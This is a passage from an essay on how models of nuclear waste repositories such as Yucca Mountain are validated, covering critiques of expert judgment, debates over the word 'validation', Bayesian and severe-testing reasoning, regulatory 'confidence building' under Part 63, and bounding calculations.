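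That goes too far, because an expert's opinion is evidence if experts of that kind have usually been right about similar questions. But the department had no such track record, and the one Shrader-Frechette cites from a neighbouring field is bad. WASH-1400, a well-known study of reactor accidents, gave ranges that should have contained the true accident frequencies nine times out of ten. By her account, every frequency obtained from operating experience fell outside its range. Without a good track record, the inference from expert confidence to safety is weak. Strengthening it would require testing the experts on questions with known answers, widening their ranges if they proved overconfident, and marking which inputs were measurements and which were opinions.

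The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised a similar worry in its review of the 1992 evaluation. Shrader-Frechette quotes its warning that the department's use of expert judgment did not generally follow the commission's "good practices". She later extended the complaint to the National Research Council's study of radiation standards for the site. In *Science versus educated guessing*, Shrader-Frechette (1996) argues that the public turns against science because scientists present educated guesses as facts. Her own case against long-term prediction also depends on expert opinion, chiefly Hodges's, so it deserves the same caution.

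### Value judgments inside the methods

Some choices look technical but partly determine how much risk other people will bear, and no calculation can show which choice is cautious enough. In one document, the department told analysts to pick "a conservative value that is within one standard deviation of the mean value". If the values follow a bell curve and higher values are more dangerous, about 16% of cases will be more dangerous than a value one standard deviation above the mean. (Shrader-Frechette says 32%, which also counts the cases more than one standard deviation below the mean.) Choosing the mean would also satisfy the instruction, but then 50% of cases would be more dangerous than the chosen value.

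Averages raise the same difficulty. Some assessors gave 43,000 years as the mean time for water to travel from the repository down to the water table, but about 1% of their calculated times were under 10,000 years. Those shorter times matter for judging how early contamination could occur.

Assessors also argued that the risk would be acceptable because the waste would be no more dangerous than natural uranium ore after about a thousand years. Shrader-Frechette answers that a natural risk can still be a bad one. By some estimates made with the Environmental Protection Agency's models, the ore causes 100 to 1,000 fatal cancers a year.

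The size of a risk does not by itself establish whether the risk is acceptable. That conclusion also requires a premise about what people should have to accept, which more data cannot supply. Assessors could state that premise, publish the full spread of their results, and show how the conclusion changes under a different premise. Shrader-Frechette wants the public to help decide the premise, since the public will bear the risk. The rules for the 2008 assessment partly met her demand, because regulators openly made the value judgment to apply the 10,000-year limit to the mean dose.

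### Which error to risk

In the 1992 article, Shrader-Frechette attributes reliance on untested models, oversimplified descriptions and sparse sampling to faulty science. She argues that these problems call for more cautious studies, and that only the extrapolation from short studies to 10,000 years counts against deep disposal at any site at present. The book adds human error as a second general obstacle. If she is right about either obstacle, the government has to decide without reliable probabilities.

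To show how much the decision rule matters, she compares two assessments of nuclear power that used the same probabilities and consequences. The Ford Foundation–Mitre study weighted each outcome by its probability, compared the totals, and recommended nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists advised against it, using the maximin rule, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

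Shrader-Frechette presents the repository decision as a choice between risking a false positive, which treats a safe site as dangerous, and a false negative, which treats a dangerous site as safe. She says it is often reasonable in pure science to guard against false positives. When a mistake could kill people and nobody knows the odds, she thinks evaluators should risk a false positive instead, for moral reasons. The victims of a false negative would not have agreed to the risk and might have no way to claim compensation. About 80% of Nevadans opposed the project, and people not yet born cannot consent at all. Shrader-Frechette (1994), in *Unsafe at any depth*, asks whether it is fair for most Americans to receive nuclear electricity while Nevadans bear the risks and costs of the waste.

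She is less consistent about the burden of proof. She argues, against the 1992 evaluation, that placing the burden on one side is unfair, and she recommends the standard of civil lawsuits, in which the side with the weightier evidence wins. But her cautious rule about errors places the burden on the repository's supporters. The two positions are compatible if the civil standard applies to beliefs about the site and the rule about errors applies to decisions about it. Her complaint about the evaluation holds either way, because its tests were lopsided. For example, the natural resources test allowed only present-day activities or resources to disqualify the site, but allowed both present and future prospects to help qualify it.

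### Storage for a century

Shrader-Frechette proposes negotiated, monitored, retrievable storage instead of permanent burial. A community would agree to host the waste above ground for about a century, and operators would monitor it and keep it retrievable. Meanwhile, scientists would keep testing sites for deep disposal and look for ways to make the waste less harmful. She also wants industry to produce less waste.

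She acknowledges that most governments and scientists disagree. Researchers representing the National Academy of Sciences had recommended burial as early as 1955, and in 1990 Don Deere, chair of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, described a worldwide scientific consensus for it. Supporters argued that burial isolates waste best and reduces cost and transport risk, and that the generation that made the waste should deal with it. Many of them did not deny the uncertainty but questioned whether waiting is any safer. According to the Belfer Center's *Uncertainty Underground*, many scientists favor geological disposal despite "substantial unknowns" in long-term projections.

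Shrader-Frechette's own evidence can be used to argue for a repository. The waste already exists, so rejecting a safe repository could also harm people if storage fails. Surface storage is safe only while somebody guards, inspects and repairs it. She cites the Environmental Protection Agency's warning that nobody can count on institutional safeguards beyond 100 years. She uses it against a repository, but it applies more directly to storage, because a sealed repository is meant to work without such safeguards. Her examples of official negligence also apply more directly to storage. At Hanford in Washington State, more than 500,000 gallons of high-level waste leaked from storage, and at Fernald in Ohio, department managers repeatedly allowed a plant to discharge uranium into nearby rivers. She also accuses one group of assessors of appealing to ignorance because they saw no significant technical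 obstacles to retrievable storage in deserts for 500 years.

She has a partial answer. Her plan covers only the first century, workers can find and repair a leak in a monitored store, and more of the burden falls on the people who produced the waste. But somebody must still bury, treat or re-store the waste when the century ends. Suppose, for illustration, that society has a 5% chance in each century of ceasing to look after the waste. The chance of getting through ten centuries without a lapse is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repeated storage therefore depends on a long-term forecast about governments, and a few decades of good management would be as short a record to base it on as the ones she criticizes.

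The United States has kept its spent fuel in storage since 1993, mainly because of political deadlock. This is some evidence that institutions can look after waste for decades, and also that they can keep postponing the decision Shrader-Frechette's plan leaves to them.

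## The defence of validation for a stated purpose

Many modelers accepted most of the critics' logic but kept using the word "validation". To them, validating a model means showing that it is good enough for a stated purpose. This is a narrower claim than the one Oreskes and colleagues attacked, and engineers and regulators routinely have to settle such claims.

### What is in doubt at a site

De Marsily, Combes and Goblet replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. As Andréassian recounts, they separated the parts of a groundwater model that are open to reasonable doubt from the parts that nobody doubts. Mass balance, the rule that water entering a volume must either leave it or stay there, is "a principle, not a theory", and no field test will overturn it. Darcy's law is an observed regularity that has held in a huge number of cases. It fails in a few, but they thought the error rarely matters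 much in practice. The doubtful parts are the parameter values and the geometry of the rock.

On this view, it is a mistake to treat the whole site model as one Popperian conjecture. If the simulated water levels are ten metres too high, a hydrologist looks for a wrong permeability or a fault missing from the model; she does not doubt the conservation of mass. De Marsily and his colleagues wanted modelers to look for such errors by predicting measurements not used in calibration. If a model does well, confidence in it increases, which they considered worthwhile even though certainty is out of reach.

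They were probably right about where the errors usually lie, but correct physical laws are not enough to make a forecast reliable. The hypothetical aquifers A, B and C all obey mass balance and Darcy's law exactly, yet their travel times differ by a factor of ten, so confidence in a forecast has to come from the site tests.

In *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1992) mostly defended their objection to the word "validation", adding that using it makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". They agreed that it is useful to check old predictions after a few years. Andréassian remarks that neither side had defined "valid" precisely. Konikow and Bredehoeft took validation to guarantee a "correct" representation of the physical world, and he finds "correct" just as vague. By this stage the two sides disagreed more about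 what to call a model that had passed its tests than about testing itself.

### Process, site and range of use

A definition of validation can remove some of the vagueness by stating what the model is valid for. Tsang (1989), in *A Broad View of Model Validation*, argued that modelers should validate every step of the modeling process, not only compare the final output with selected experiments. In a 1991 article, he tied validation to a particular process, site and range of use. Under that definition, calling a model "validated" is incomplete without specifying all three.

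In *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment*, Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991) use an example to show why the range matters. Suppose a model uses a constant retardation factor, which is how many times slower a dissolved substance moves than the water because it sticks to rock. A modeler can probably find a value that reproduces a tracer test at one water speed. If the true factor changes with speed, the model will be wrong at every other speed. Similarly, models with and without matrix diffusion give the same results when water moves fast and differ only when it moves slowly. This makes repository models hard to test, because an experimenter who wants an answer within a few years often has to drive the water faster than it naturally flows.

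Some tests go further and check a model at a different site under different conditions. Davis and colleagues suggest testing the model at a place with geology similar to the repository site's but a much wetter climate. In 1986, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed four levels of test for river models. In the hardest, the modeler calibrates on one catchment and then predicts the flow in a neighbouring catchment under contrasting conditions, such as dry years instead of wet ones. Klemeš later told Andréassian privately that he had always expected modelers to avoid these tests, because they knew their models would not pass.

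### Adequacy against a regulation

Davis and Olague worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and the three wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They drew on Sandia's work in INTRAVAL, an international project that compared transport models with experiments. In their view, comparing a model with data can only show that it is "invalid" or "not invalid", much as a jury can find a defendant "not guilty" without finding him innocent. Confidence in a model comes from finding it "not invalid" over a wide range of conditions.

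They also say that the confidence is for judging compliance. A scientist may want a full explanation of everything observed, but a regulator needs only a description good enough for that purpose. A model might get the pattern of moisture in the rock wrong and still be adequate, as long as it predicts the quantities in the regulation, such as a contaminant's concentration or travel time.

The law gave a further reason to test models at the site itself. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted arbitrarily when it used a computer model called CRSTER to limit sulfur dioxide from two power plants in Ohio without ever comparing the model's predictions with measurements at those plants. A regulator who gave up testing a model because proof is impossible would have had difficulty defending its use before that court.

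Davis and colleagues leave the regulator to judge what is "adequate" and set no threshold. They call this judgment subjective and say the regulator should consider whether the tests were relevant to the intended use, how well the model did in them, how many tests are enough, and how well the site data fit the model's description of the site.

Oreskes and colleagues objected that this approach assumes the regulation is itself adequate. The problem later arose at Yucca Mountain, where a model could have been adequate for the original 10,000-year limit but useless for predicting the largest doses, which come much later. After a court rejected that limit, modelers had to answer a different question. Defenders can fairly reply that those who write a rule must decide whether it protects people, and that no test of a groundwater model could settle this. But then an honest claim has to name the rule,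 as in "adequate for showing compliance over 10,000 years", rather than just say "validated".

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Philosophers have supplied a better answer to the argument from affirming the consequent than the hydrologists did. Bayesians treat confirmation as a change in probability. Take aquifers A and B again, with their identical water levels and their travel times of about 23,000 and 2,300 years. For any observation E, Bayes' rule gives

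(odds of A against B after E) = (odds before E) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the observation is if A is right than if B is right.

Suppose the modelers start by giving the two models even odds. They drill a new well halfway along the aquifer and find the water 18.75 m above the outlet, as both models predict. If a match this close had a 90% chance under either model, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The odds therefore stay even, and would do so even after a hundred more wells with the same result.

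The match does count against other models. A model D, with the transmissivity of A but twice the recharge, would have predicted a water level of 37.5 m. If A, B and D each started with a probability of one-third, and the observed level had only a 1% chance under D, then D drops to about 0.6% and A and B rise to nearly 50% each. The modelers have learned something about the ratio of recharge to transmissivity, but they still can't tell whether the travel time is 23,000 years or 2,300.

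Now suppose a laboratory dates water from a deep well near the outlet and finds it more than 10,000 years old. Say this result has an 80% chance if A is right and, because older water might have leaked in from below, a 10% chance if B is right. All these chances are invented. The ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of about 89% if A and B are the only candidates.

The logicians are right that the old water does not prove A. Proof would require a result that is impossible under B, and tests on real rock rarely produce one. But evidence that falls short of proof can still change the odds greatly. Another, independent kind of evidence with a ratio of 8 would raise the odds to 64 to 1. Testing more water from the same well at the same laboratory would add much less, because a leak of older water would distort that result too. This arithmetic supports the advice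 of Oreskes and colleagues to prefer varied tests to repeated ones.

The calculation is seriously limited because it compares only the models that somebody has thought of. If the real aquifer contains an unsuspected fault, the odds can come to strongly favour A or B even though both models are wrong.

### Severe tests and adequacy for purpose

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, assesses evidence without starting odds, which is attractive when nobody can defend choosing even odds. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) she argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is "severe", meaning that the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. The new well was a severe test of the claim that the ratio of recharge to transmissivity is about right, but it did not test the claim that water takes more than 10,000 years to reach the outlet,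 because B would have passed as well.

Heavy calibration makes a test less severe for the same reason. Davis and colleagues raise this problem in practical terms, warning that the more uncertain the input data are, the harder it is to conclude that a model is acceptable.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works mainly on climate models, proposes that evaluators test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is true. Every model leaves something out, so everyone knows before any test that the claim "this model is true" is false. But the claim "this model gives the travel time to within a factor of three" may be true of a model that is wrong in many other ways, and evidence can count for or against it. If the real aquifer is B, aquifer model A is still adequate for predicting steady water levels, but not for predicting travel time.

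The 1994 logical argument concerns truth, so it does not rule out claims that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. Here, though, the purpose is to forecast repository behavior over thousands of years, so evidence of adequacy from short tests must still hold over that period.

Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, are more optimistic. They describe validation as a gradual build-up of trust and point out that physicists successfully predict the behavior of gases and fluids while ignoring most molecular detail. A yearly dose is also a coarse quantity, so predicting it doesn't require knowing the path of each technetium atom. But averages are predictable when many small irregularities cancel out, and a single open fracture can prevent them from doing so.

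### Predicting and explaining

Andréassian thinks that the two sides of the 1992 debate often talked past each other because a model can be good in two ways, by predicting well or by correctly describing how the system works. He wants modelers to judge these separately. He takes from the ecologist Hal Caswell the point that the same model can succeed as a predictor and fail as a theory, and, like Oreskes, he cites Ptolemy's astronomy. In his own definition, he calls validation "possible and necessary". He says modelers should judge predictions at least against data they did not use for calibration, and preferably against data that require more extrapolation.

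He allows that a user may prefer a strong predictor to a good explanation. That is sensible for a river forecast, since the user will find out within weeks if the model stops working. Repository modelers can check predictions over a few decades at most. After that, their reason for trusting the model is that it has the right processes and structure, which a good fit alone doesn't establish. They therefore need evidence that the model explains the repository's behavior correctly as well as evidence that it predicts well.

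### A blind test on one fracture

The Swedish repository company SKB has recently tried purpose-based validation. Finsterle and Lanyon (2022), in *Pragmatic Validation of Numerical Models Used for the Assessment of Radioactive Waste Repositories*, had aimed only to support a site model's usefulness for a specific purpose. In SKB's version, modelers first state what the model is for. They then choose a measurable quantity relevant to that use and, before seeing the data, decide how large an error they will accept.

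Finsterle (2026), in *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2*, reviewed four teams' use of this method on a 20 by 20 by 25 cm block of rock with a single natural fracture through it. The teams used laser scans of the fracture's two surfaces to predict how much water would flow through the fracture as a press squeezed the block. The organizers withheld the measured flows until the predictions were complete.

Most of the models predicted far too much flow, by one to several orders of magnitude. Most did reproduce the drop in flow as the load increased, but that was a much less severe test, because almost any model in which pressure closes a fracture will show such a drop. The teams attributed much of the error to their estimates of the gap between the fracture surfaces. Flow through a smooth, narrow gap rises with the cube of its width, so overestimating the width by a factor of three overestimates the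 flow by a factor of 27. De Marsily and his colleagues had said that the uncertainty lay in this kind of geometry, but some teams also wondered whether Darcy's law was good enough here.

None of the teams had said in advance how much error it would accept. Their verdicts ranged from successful validation with high confidence to a fundamental failure of the modeling tools, and Finsterle found no clear justification for either. He thinks some teams were too optimistic about their models and others may have been too pessimistic, since a prediction ten times too high may be good enough for some purposes but useless for others. Unless a team sets a limit beforehand, it can call almost any result "fit for purpose".

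Three of the four teams concluded that their models needed new concepts or further calibration. Fitting the models to the flow measurements reduced the errors considerably, but those measurements could then no longer be used to test the models. The improved fit also could not support the original idea that scans of a fracture's surfaces are enough to predict the flow through it. Finsterle says the teams would need a new, independent set of data to test the revised models.

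## How regulators moved from validation to confidence building and model support

In repository licensing, the regulator decides what counts as "good enough for a stated purpose" and must turn that idea into instructions an applicant can follow. Official definitions of validation grew weaker between the early 1980s and 2001. The rules for Yucca Mountain then required the "technical basis" of the models instead of validation.

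### From "correct" to "acceptable"

In 1999, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Swedish regulator SKI published a joint white paper on validation that collects many earlier definitions. The table adds the Department of Energy's 1986 wording.

| Year | Body | Standard for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | NRC staff | "a correct representation of the process or system for which it is intended" |
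| 1985 | International Atomic Energy Agency | "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system" |
| 1986 | Department of Energy | "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world" |
| 1993 | International Atomic Energy Agency | enough testing to ensure "an acceptable level of predictive accuracy" over the conditions of use |
| 1993 | Nordic regulators | "validated as far as practicable" |
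| 1998 | Department of Energy | "an acceptable representation of the process or system for which it is intended" |

The early definitions describe a valid model as one that matches the world, but they include no way to check whether a model does. The two staffs criticize such definitions as ambiguous and of no practical help. The atomic energy agency's 1993 definition includes a test, but nobody could complete that test for a repository, because its conditions of use extend over many thousands of years. The department's 1998 definition is almost the same as the NRC's from 1983, with "acceptable" in place of "correct".

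Unlike the glossaries, the regulations were binding on applicants, but they were less demanding. Section 60.21 of the NRC's general repository rules requires an applicant to support its models of future conditions with an appropriate combination of methods, such as field tests, laboratory tests that represent field conditions, monitoring data and natural analogue studies. That paragraph of the rule does not mention validation.

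The joint NRC-SKI white paper took at least six years to appear. In *Review and Comment on the Regulatory Aspects of a Joint NRC-SKI Technical Paper*, Youngblood (1993) asked the NRC's lawyers to review a draft. A summary for a 1994 conference, *Model validation from a regulatory perspective*, said that full scientific validation of repository models "may be impossible". By 1999, NRC and SKI staff were calling it "a practical impossibility", and they used the term "confidence building" to acknowledge this. Neither agency made the white paper formal guidance, so applicants did not have to follow it.

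The binding rules for Yucca Mountain, known as Part 63, date from 2001. *Purpose and nature of findings*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), shows that they were still in force in July 2026. They require a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, because proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". Section 63.114, reproduced in FindLaw's *Requirements for performance assessment*, requires an applicant to provide the technical basis for its models, such as comparisons with more detailed models "and/or" with laboratory tests, field investigations and natural analogues. The Department of Energy's guidelines for judging the site's suitability, also on FindLaw, repeat this requirement almost word for word.

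NRC staff now call such evidence "model support". The draft *Guidance for Conducting Technical Analyses for 10 CFR Part 61* (Esh, Grossman and colleagues, 2016), which covers low-level waste, has a section with that name.

The older rule listed only kinds of observation. Because of the "and/or", the newer rule, read literally, would let an applicant support a model solely by showing that it agrees with another model. That reading is hard to defend because the general part of the rule calls for applicants to support their models with data, however limited, from tests, monitoring and analogues.

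### The white paper's six steps

For regulatory purposes, the two staffs define validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended use, and they use "validation" and "confidence building" interchangeably. The developer must show that the model has an adequate scientific basis as well as sufficient accuracy, so a speculative model with no plausible theory or evidence behind it does not qualify.

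The staffs set out a six-step procedure and illustrate part of it with a hypothetical Swedish repository. In step 1, the developer chooses its argument by naming the quantity at issue, such as a dose, and deciding how far to rely on each barrier. If it believes that its canisters are very stable but that nobody can say much about how radionuclides would move through the distant rock, it will rest most of its case on the canisters.

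In step 2 the developer sets a goal for each model, stating what the model must predict, how much confidence the case requires, and what kind of evidence would provide it. The canister model now needs a lot of support and the rock model rather little. In step 3 the developer searches the literature for existing support for each model. In step 4 the developer compares that support with the goal and, if there is enough, documents the evidence and stops.

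Suppose reviewers find the canister model weak. At step 5, the developer can decide to rely less on the canisters and more on the rock, which means returning to step 1 and finding better evidence for the rock model. Or it can go on to step 6, do more research on corrosion, and compare the support with the goal again.

A developer can therefore deal with a weak model by relying on it less, which is sensible engineering if another barrier can provide the needed safety. As a result, evidence that a model is weak is more likely to change the safety argument than to end the project.

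A hypothetical example shows why the staffs want more support for a model the more the decision depends on it. Suppose a repository would give people 30 mSv a year if nothing held the waste back. According to the models, the packages cut this dose 1,000-fold and the aquifer cuts it another tenfold, to 0.003 mSv. If the aquifer did nothing, the dose would be 0.03 mSv, still well below Yucca Mountain's limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years. If the packages did nothing, it would be 3 mSv, twenty times the limit. A developer with a fixed research budget should therefore spend most of it on the packages.

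However, the developer's ranking of the models depends on those same models. If the packages cut the dose only 20-fold, the total would be exactly 0.15 mSv with the aquifer working and 1.5 mSv without it. The outcome would then depend on the model that had received the least attention. The staffs want developers to repeat the assessment as data arrive and reconsider which models matter each time. That will help only if the new data reveal the error in the package model.

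The developer carries the burden of proof throughout. It sets the goals, gathers the evidence, and first judges whether a model is valid, a judgment the staffs describe as subjective. The regulator then examines that judgment, sometimes with its own models, which need less support because nobody relies on them to demonstrate safety. The regulator has no duty to fill any gaps it finds in the developer's case.

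Some members of the public thought that this gave the developer too much control. The NRC received more than 900 comments on its draft plan for reviewing a Yucca Mountain application, and answered them in the notice for *Yucca Mountain Review Plan, NUREG-1804, Revision 2, Final Report* (2003). One commenter objected that without definitive criteria, the developer could decide how important almost every part of the repository was, and therefore how closely the NRC would examine it. The NRC replied that its own staff choose which areas need independent analysis. But their choice depends partly on the developer's material. Under a draft of the plan, reviewers would use what they learned from the application's description of the repository's barriers to decide which scenarios and which of 14 simplified models deserved the most attention.

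The white paper gives no numerical limit for acceptable error. After reviewing the international validation projects, the staffs doubted that anyone could devise a measure of validity to suit every model. They thought a developer might, at most, sort its models into two to five classes by how much support each needs. A developer could still set an error limit before a test, as in the Swedish company SKB's later method, but the staffs didn't ask for this.

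### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory tests give the experimenter the most control. Someone who pushes water through a rock core knows the water's chemistry and speed, so a wrong prediction is hard to blame on unknown conditions. If a model of the whole site fails badly even at this scale, that is strong evidence against the model, according to the white paper. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for the model, because collecting the sample may have damaged it, the test lasts a few years at most, and the way heat, water and chemistry affect one another underground is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

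Field tests, such as heating a block of rock or following a tracer through it, cover larger distances in real rock, but the experimenters never know exactly what state the rock was in beforehand or where water enters and leaves it. At Yucca Mountain, the department's modelers also predicted what new boreholes and tunnels would encounter and compared the predictions with the findings. They had to record each prediction beforehand because they later used the same findings to recalibrate the model.

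Only natural analogues provide evidence from periods as long as those a repository model covers. Around an old uranium deposit, groundwater has had time to carry radionuclides through rock much as it might carry them away from a repository, but nobody recorded the history. Suppose geologists find uranium 50 m from an ore body. If water has been moving the uranium for a million years, its average speed is 0.05 mm a year. If the rock was dry until 10,000 years ago, the speed is 5 mm a year. A modeler free to choose the history could fit the same deposit with models whose speeds differ a hundredfold.

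A study in Oman had this kind of problem. Springs there produce very alkaline water, chemically similar to water that has been in contact with cement, which many repository designs use. CHEMVAL, a European project of the late 1980s, used Oman as one of four test cases for computer codes that calculate how much of an element will dissolve and in what form. The codes gave reliable estimates for the other three, which came from an underground laboratory in Belgium, a salt dome in Germany and the waste trenches at Maxey Flats. They did less well on Oman because, according to the white paper, the field data were inaccurate and the minerals in the source rock were uncertain. Since these problems could explain the mismatch, it could not show that the codes were wrong, but it didn't support them either.

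Specialists disagreed about how much to expect from analogues. Hoxie wrote in 1993 that they were indispensable for validating long-term models. Sagar and Wittmeyer were pessimistic about using them for quantitative tests because nobody controls the conditions. In 1997 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reviewed ten performance assessments and reported that modelers had made little direct use of data from analogues. Analogues are more useful for finding processes that a model leaves out. An old deposit may reveal a process that no laboratory test could detect because its effects take thousands of years to become visible.

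Ancient artefacts can also serve as analogues, but they give a biased sample. Winograd pointed out in 1986 that some archaeological remains up to 40,000 years old have survived in the unsaturated ground of dry regions, the same kind of setting as Yucca Mountain. He also recognized that archaeologists mostly study what survived. The remains show that preservation for that long is possible, but they can't show how often it happens unless someone can estimate how much has decayed.

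The staffs particularly recommend treating the repository site itself as an analogue. If a model can reproduce how the site's groundwater and its chemistry reached their present state, it has passed a test in the right rock over a long period. This supports models of water and rock much more than models of the waste packages, because nothing in the mountain's past resembles hot waste inside a nickel alloy. Part 63 states that, apart from a few analogues, engineers have little experience of how complex structures perform beyond a few hundred years.

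A total system performance assessment uses simplified models, such as the stored breakthrough curves for the aquifer at Yucca Mountain. Comparing these with more detailed models shows whether the simplification has lost anything important. If measurements support a detailed model, they also lend some support to the simplified one. But if the detailed model misrepresents the aquifer, the simplified one will too, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

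Developers also build the case for the whole assessment from the evidence for its parts. In 1998 the department's staff accepted that nobody can validate a model of the whole system, but thought that they could make one credible by showing that it properly handles single processes or simple combinations of them. The white paper is more cautious, saying that testing the parts one at a time gives less confidence than testing them linked together. Where linked tests are impractical, it calls for a careful theoretical check of how the parts interact.

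Peer reviewers can notice a missing process or a circular argument that an experiment may never reveal. At the Stripa mine in Sweden, an international project treated a model as valid for a given use if a group of experts found it acceptable. The NRC and SKI staffs, however, thought peer review might have little value for a licensing decision unless the material under review was supported by quantitative analysis of experiments or by other evidence, such as interpretations of natural analogues.

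Monitoring under Part 63 is called "performance confirmation". It begins during the site studies, before the license application, and continues until permanent closure. It is meant to check the assumptions, data and analyses behind the license. According to NRC staff, the program must show, where practicable, whether the conditions workers find underground stay within the limits assumed in the licensing review.

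The main advantage of performance confirmation over the other kinds of support is that it can reveal a wrong assumption while people can still act on it. For example, if an assessment assumed that 1 to 10 mm of water a year would seep down to the tunnels and instruments then measured 40 mm, the waste could still be retrieved, because the design must allow retrieval until the program is complete and the commission has reviewed the results. But performance confirmation can test only the starting conditions and the first decades of behavior.

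Some commenters on the review plan feared that the department would use performance confirmation to put off unfinished site studies. The NRC answered that it could not grant a license until the applicant showed that it met the requirements, and that knowledge of the site would keep growing in any case. This answer is reasonable if the unfinished work would only refine the models. If the work could overturn a model, the commission would be approving construction before it had the relevant evidence.

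### Whether only the word changed

A skeptic can make a good case that only the word changed. The regulators' staffs treated the old and new terms as interchangeable, and the kinds of evidence in Part 63 are much the same as in the older rule. Neither regulator said how much error would make it refuse to rely on a model. The Sandia modelers whom Oreskes and colleagues criticized had already called validation a process of building confidence.

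The applicant's duties nevertheless became more definite. In the department's 1992 evaluation of Yucca Mountain, a complete lack of data would have counted in the site's favor, as Shrader-Frechette complained. Under Part 63, a lack of data counts against the application because it leaves the applicant's model without a technical basis. The applicant must also describe what each barrier contributes, so reviewers can see which models the case depends on.

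The white paper goes further, though only as advice. It recommends that developers identify rival conceptual models, design tests to distinguish them, and record why they accepted or rejected each one. It also advises against testing a model with the data used to calibrate it, or arbitrarily leaving out inconvenient measurements. If developers followed this advice, critics could check their reasoning in detail, which they could not do if the developers only announced that the model was "validated".

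It is less clear what would make a regulator reject a model. The easy cases are models that have no scientific basis, fail small-scale tests by more than their use allows, or have passed only a test that used their own calibration data. Most real models will fall between these cases and a clear success, so the decision will require judgment. The NRC can deny a license, grant it, or grant it with conditions, but it cannot order an applicant to adopt a particular design or analysis. An applicant whose model the NRC finds inadequate can submit more evidence or a different argument.

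Under this approach, modelers are not asked to say beforehand what result would make them give up a model. A developer who follows the white paper sets goals before collecting new evidence, but the goals can be qualitative. If the goal is "moderate confidence in the aquifer model", it is hard to think of a measurement that would clearly contradict it. A goal such as "predicts the tracer's arrival time to within a factor of three" would have given the regulator something definite to enforce, at least for that test.

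The binding requirement became narrower in one respect. An earlier version of the rule, given in *NRC Requirements for Performance Assessment*, required a technical basis for the models used in the assessment, regardless of the period they covered. The dose limit then applied for only 10,000 years. The NRC amended Part 63 in 2009, after the Environmental Protection Agency extended its standard to the end of geologic stability. The current text, as given by FindLaw, requires a technical basis for the models that represent the first 10,000 years and treats the same methods as sufficient for the period after that.

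The rule does not require separate support for the models over the period that matters most to the million-year limit. In the 2008 assessment, undisturbed packages rarely failed before 100,000 years, and the highest dose came after the first 10,000 years. Some of the support for the early period also applies later, because the same physics will hold in the year 200,000.

Kessler, Swift and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations on Postclosure Aspects of Generic Standards for the Permanent Disposal*, a report for the American Nuclear Society, propose ending the numerical dose limits for future repositories at 10,000 years. From then until a million years, an applicant would have to examine the relevant features, events and processes and show that they are unlikely to make the repository behave very differently. The applicant would no longer have to defend a particular dose for the year 500,000,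 but would still have to defend a claim about how corrosion and groundwater will behave by then, and much of the evidence would come from the same kinds of models and analogues.

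## Bounding calculations and robustness in place of best-estimate prediction

A license applicant has to show that the dose people receive in the year 500,000 will be below a limit, not what the dose will be. It may be able to do this without an accurate prediction. If a deliberately pessimistic calculation meets the limit, the true dose should meet it too. The argument is similar if the calculated dose stays below the limit after analysts remove a barrier from the model.

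Reviewers of the Yucca Mountain project recommended this approach because they doubted that prediction was possible. Congress had asked for an assessment of the repository's "probable behavior". The Department of Energy completed it in 1998, and its contractor had a panel of outside experts review it. The TSPA Peer Review Panel's *Final Report* (1999) concluded that such an assessment might be beyond any scientific team, given the complexity of the site and the limited data that could be collected in a reasonable time. The panel recommended bounding calculations together with design changes for processes that seemed too hard to model realistically, such as the combined effects of heat, water and chemistry around the tunnels. It noted that bounding calculations need less data and that regulators generally find them credible.

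In their white paper, the staffs of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Swedish counterpart similarly accept models that are not meant to predict the exact outcome, provided that the assumptions lead to conservative estimates, which show the repository performing worse than it actually will.

### Four ways to do without a prediction

A bounding value sets a single input at its worst credible extreme. In the 1998 assessment, modelers assumed that technetium and iodine do not stick to rock at all, because laboratory tests had detected no sticking. If they do stick, they will reach the wells later than the model predicts.

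A conservative model simplifies a whole process in ways that increase the predicted harm. The department's 1995 assessment treated a waste package as completely failed once the first pinhole penetrated its wall. Real pits and cracks would be narrow, and corrosion products might block them, so the waste would probably escape much more slowly. The 1998 modelers dropped this assumption but still assumed that a film of water would instantly cover the fuel inside a penetrated package, which the panel also considered highly conservative.

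In a barrier-neutralization study, analysts remove a barrier from the model and recalculate the dose. In 2000 the department presented such studies to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body that reviews its work. The Board (2000) asked why the analysts had removed some barriers completely but the waste package only partly. The studies suggested that the package might be the most important barrier, but removing only part of it did not show how bad its complete loss would be. *"One-On" Style Performance Analysis* (Mehta, Lee and colleagues, 2002) instead compared the natural and engineered barriers by adding barriers to the model one at a time. An applicant can also leave a barrier out of its case for compliance. For example, the white paper suggests that the department might assume that radionuclides enter the water table directly, and so avoid modeling their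 movement down through the unsaturated rock.

A robust design changes the repository so that a doubtful prediction matters less. Salts in the dust on a hot waste package can absorb moisture from the air and form a little brine, which may then corrode the metal at isolated spots, a process called deliquescence-induced localized corrosion. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2008) suggested in a September letter that keeping the package surfaces below about 150°C could prevent this corrosion from starting. The department would then not have to predict how far the corrosion would spread, but it would need evidence that 150°C is low enough and that it could keep every package that cool. The board's *Moving Beyond the Viability Assessment* (1999) had already suggested ventilated, cooler designs as a way to reduce uncertainties and simplify the analysis.

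### Knowing which direction is worse

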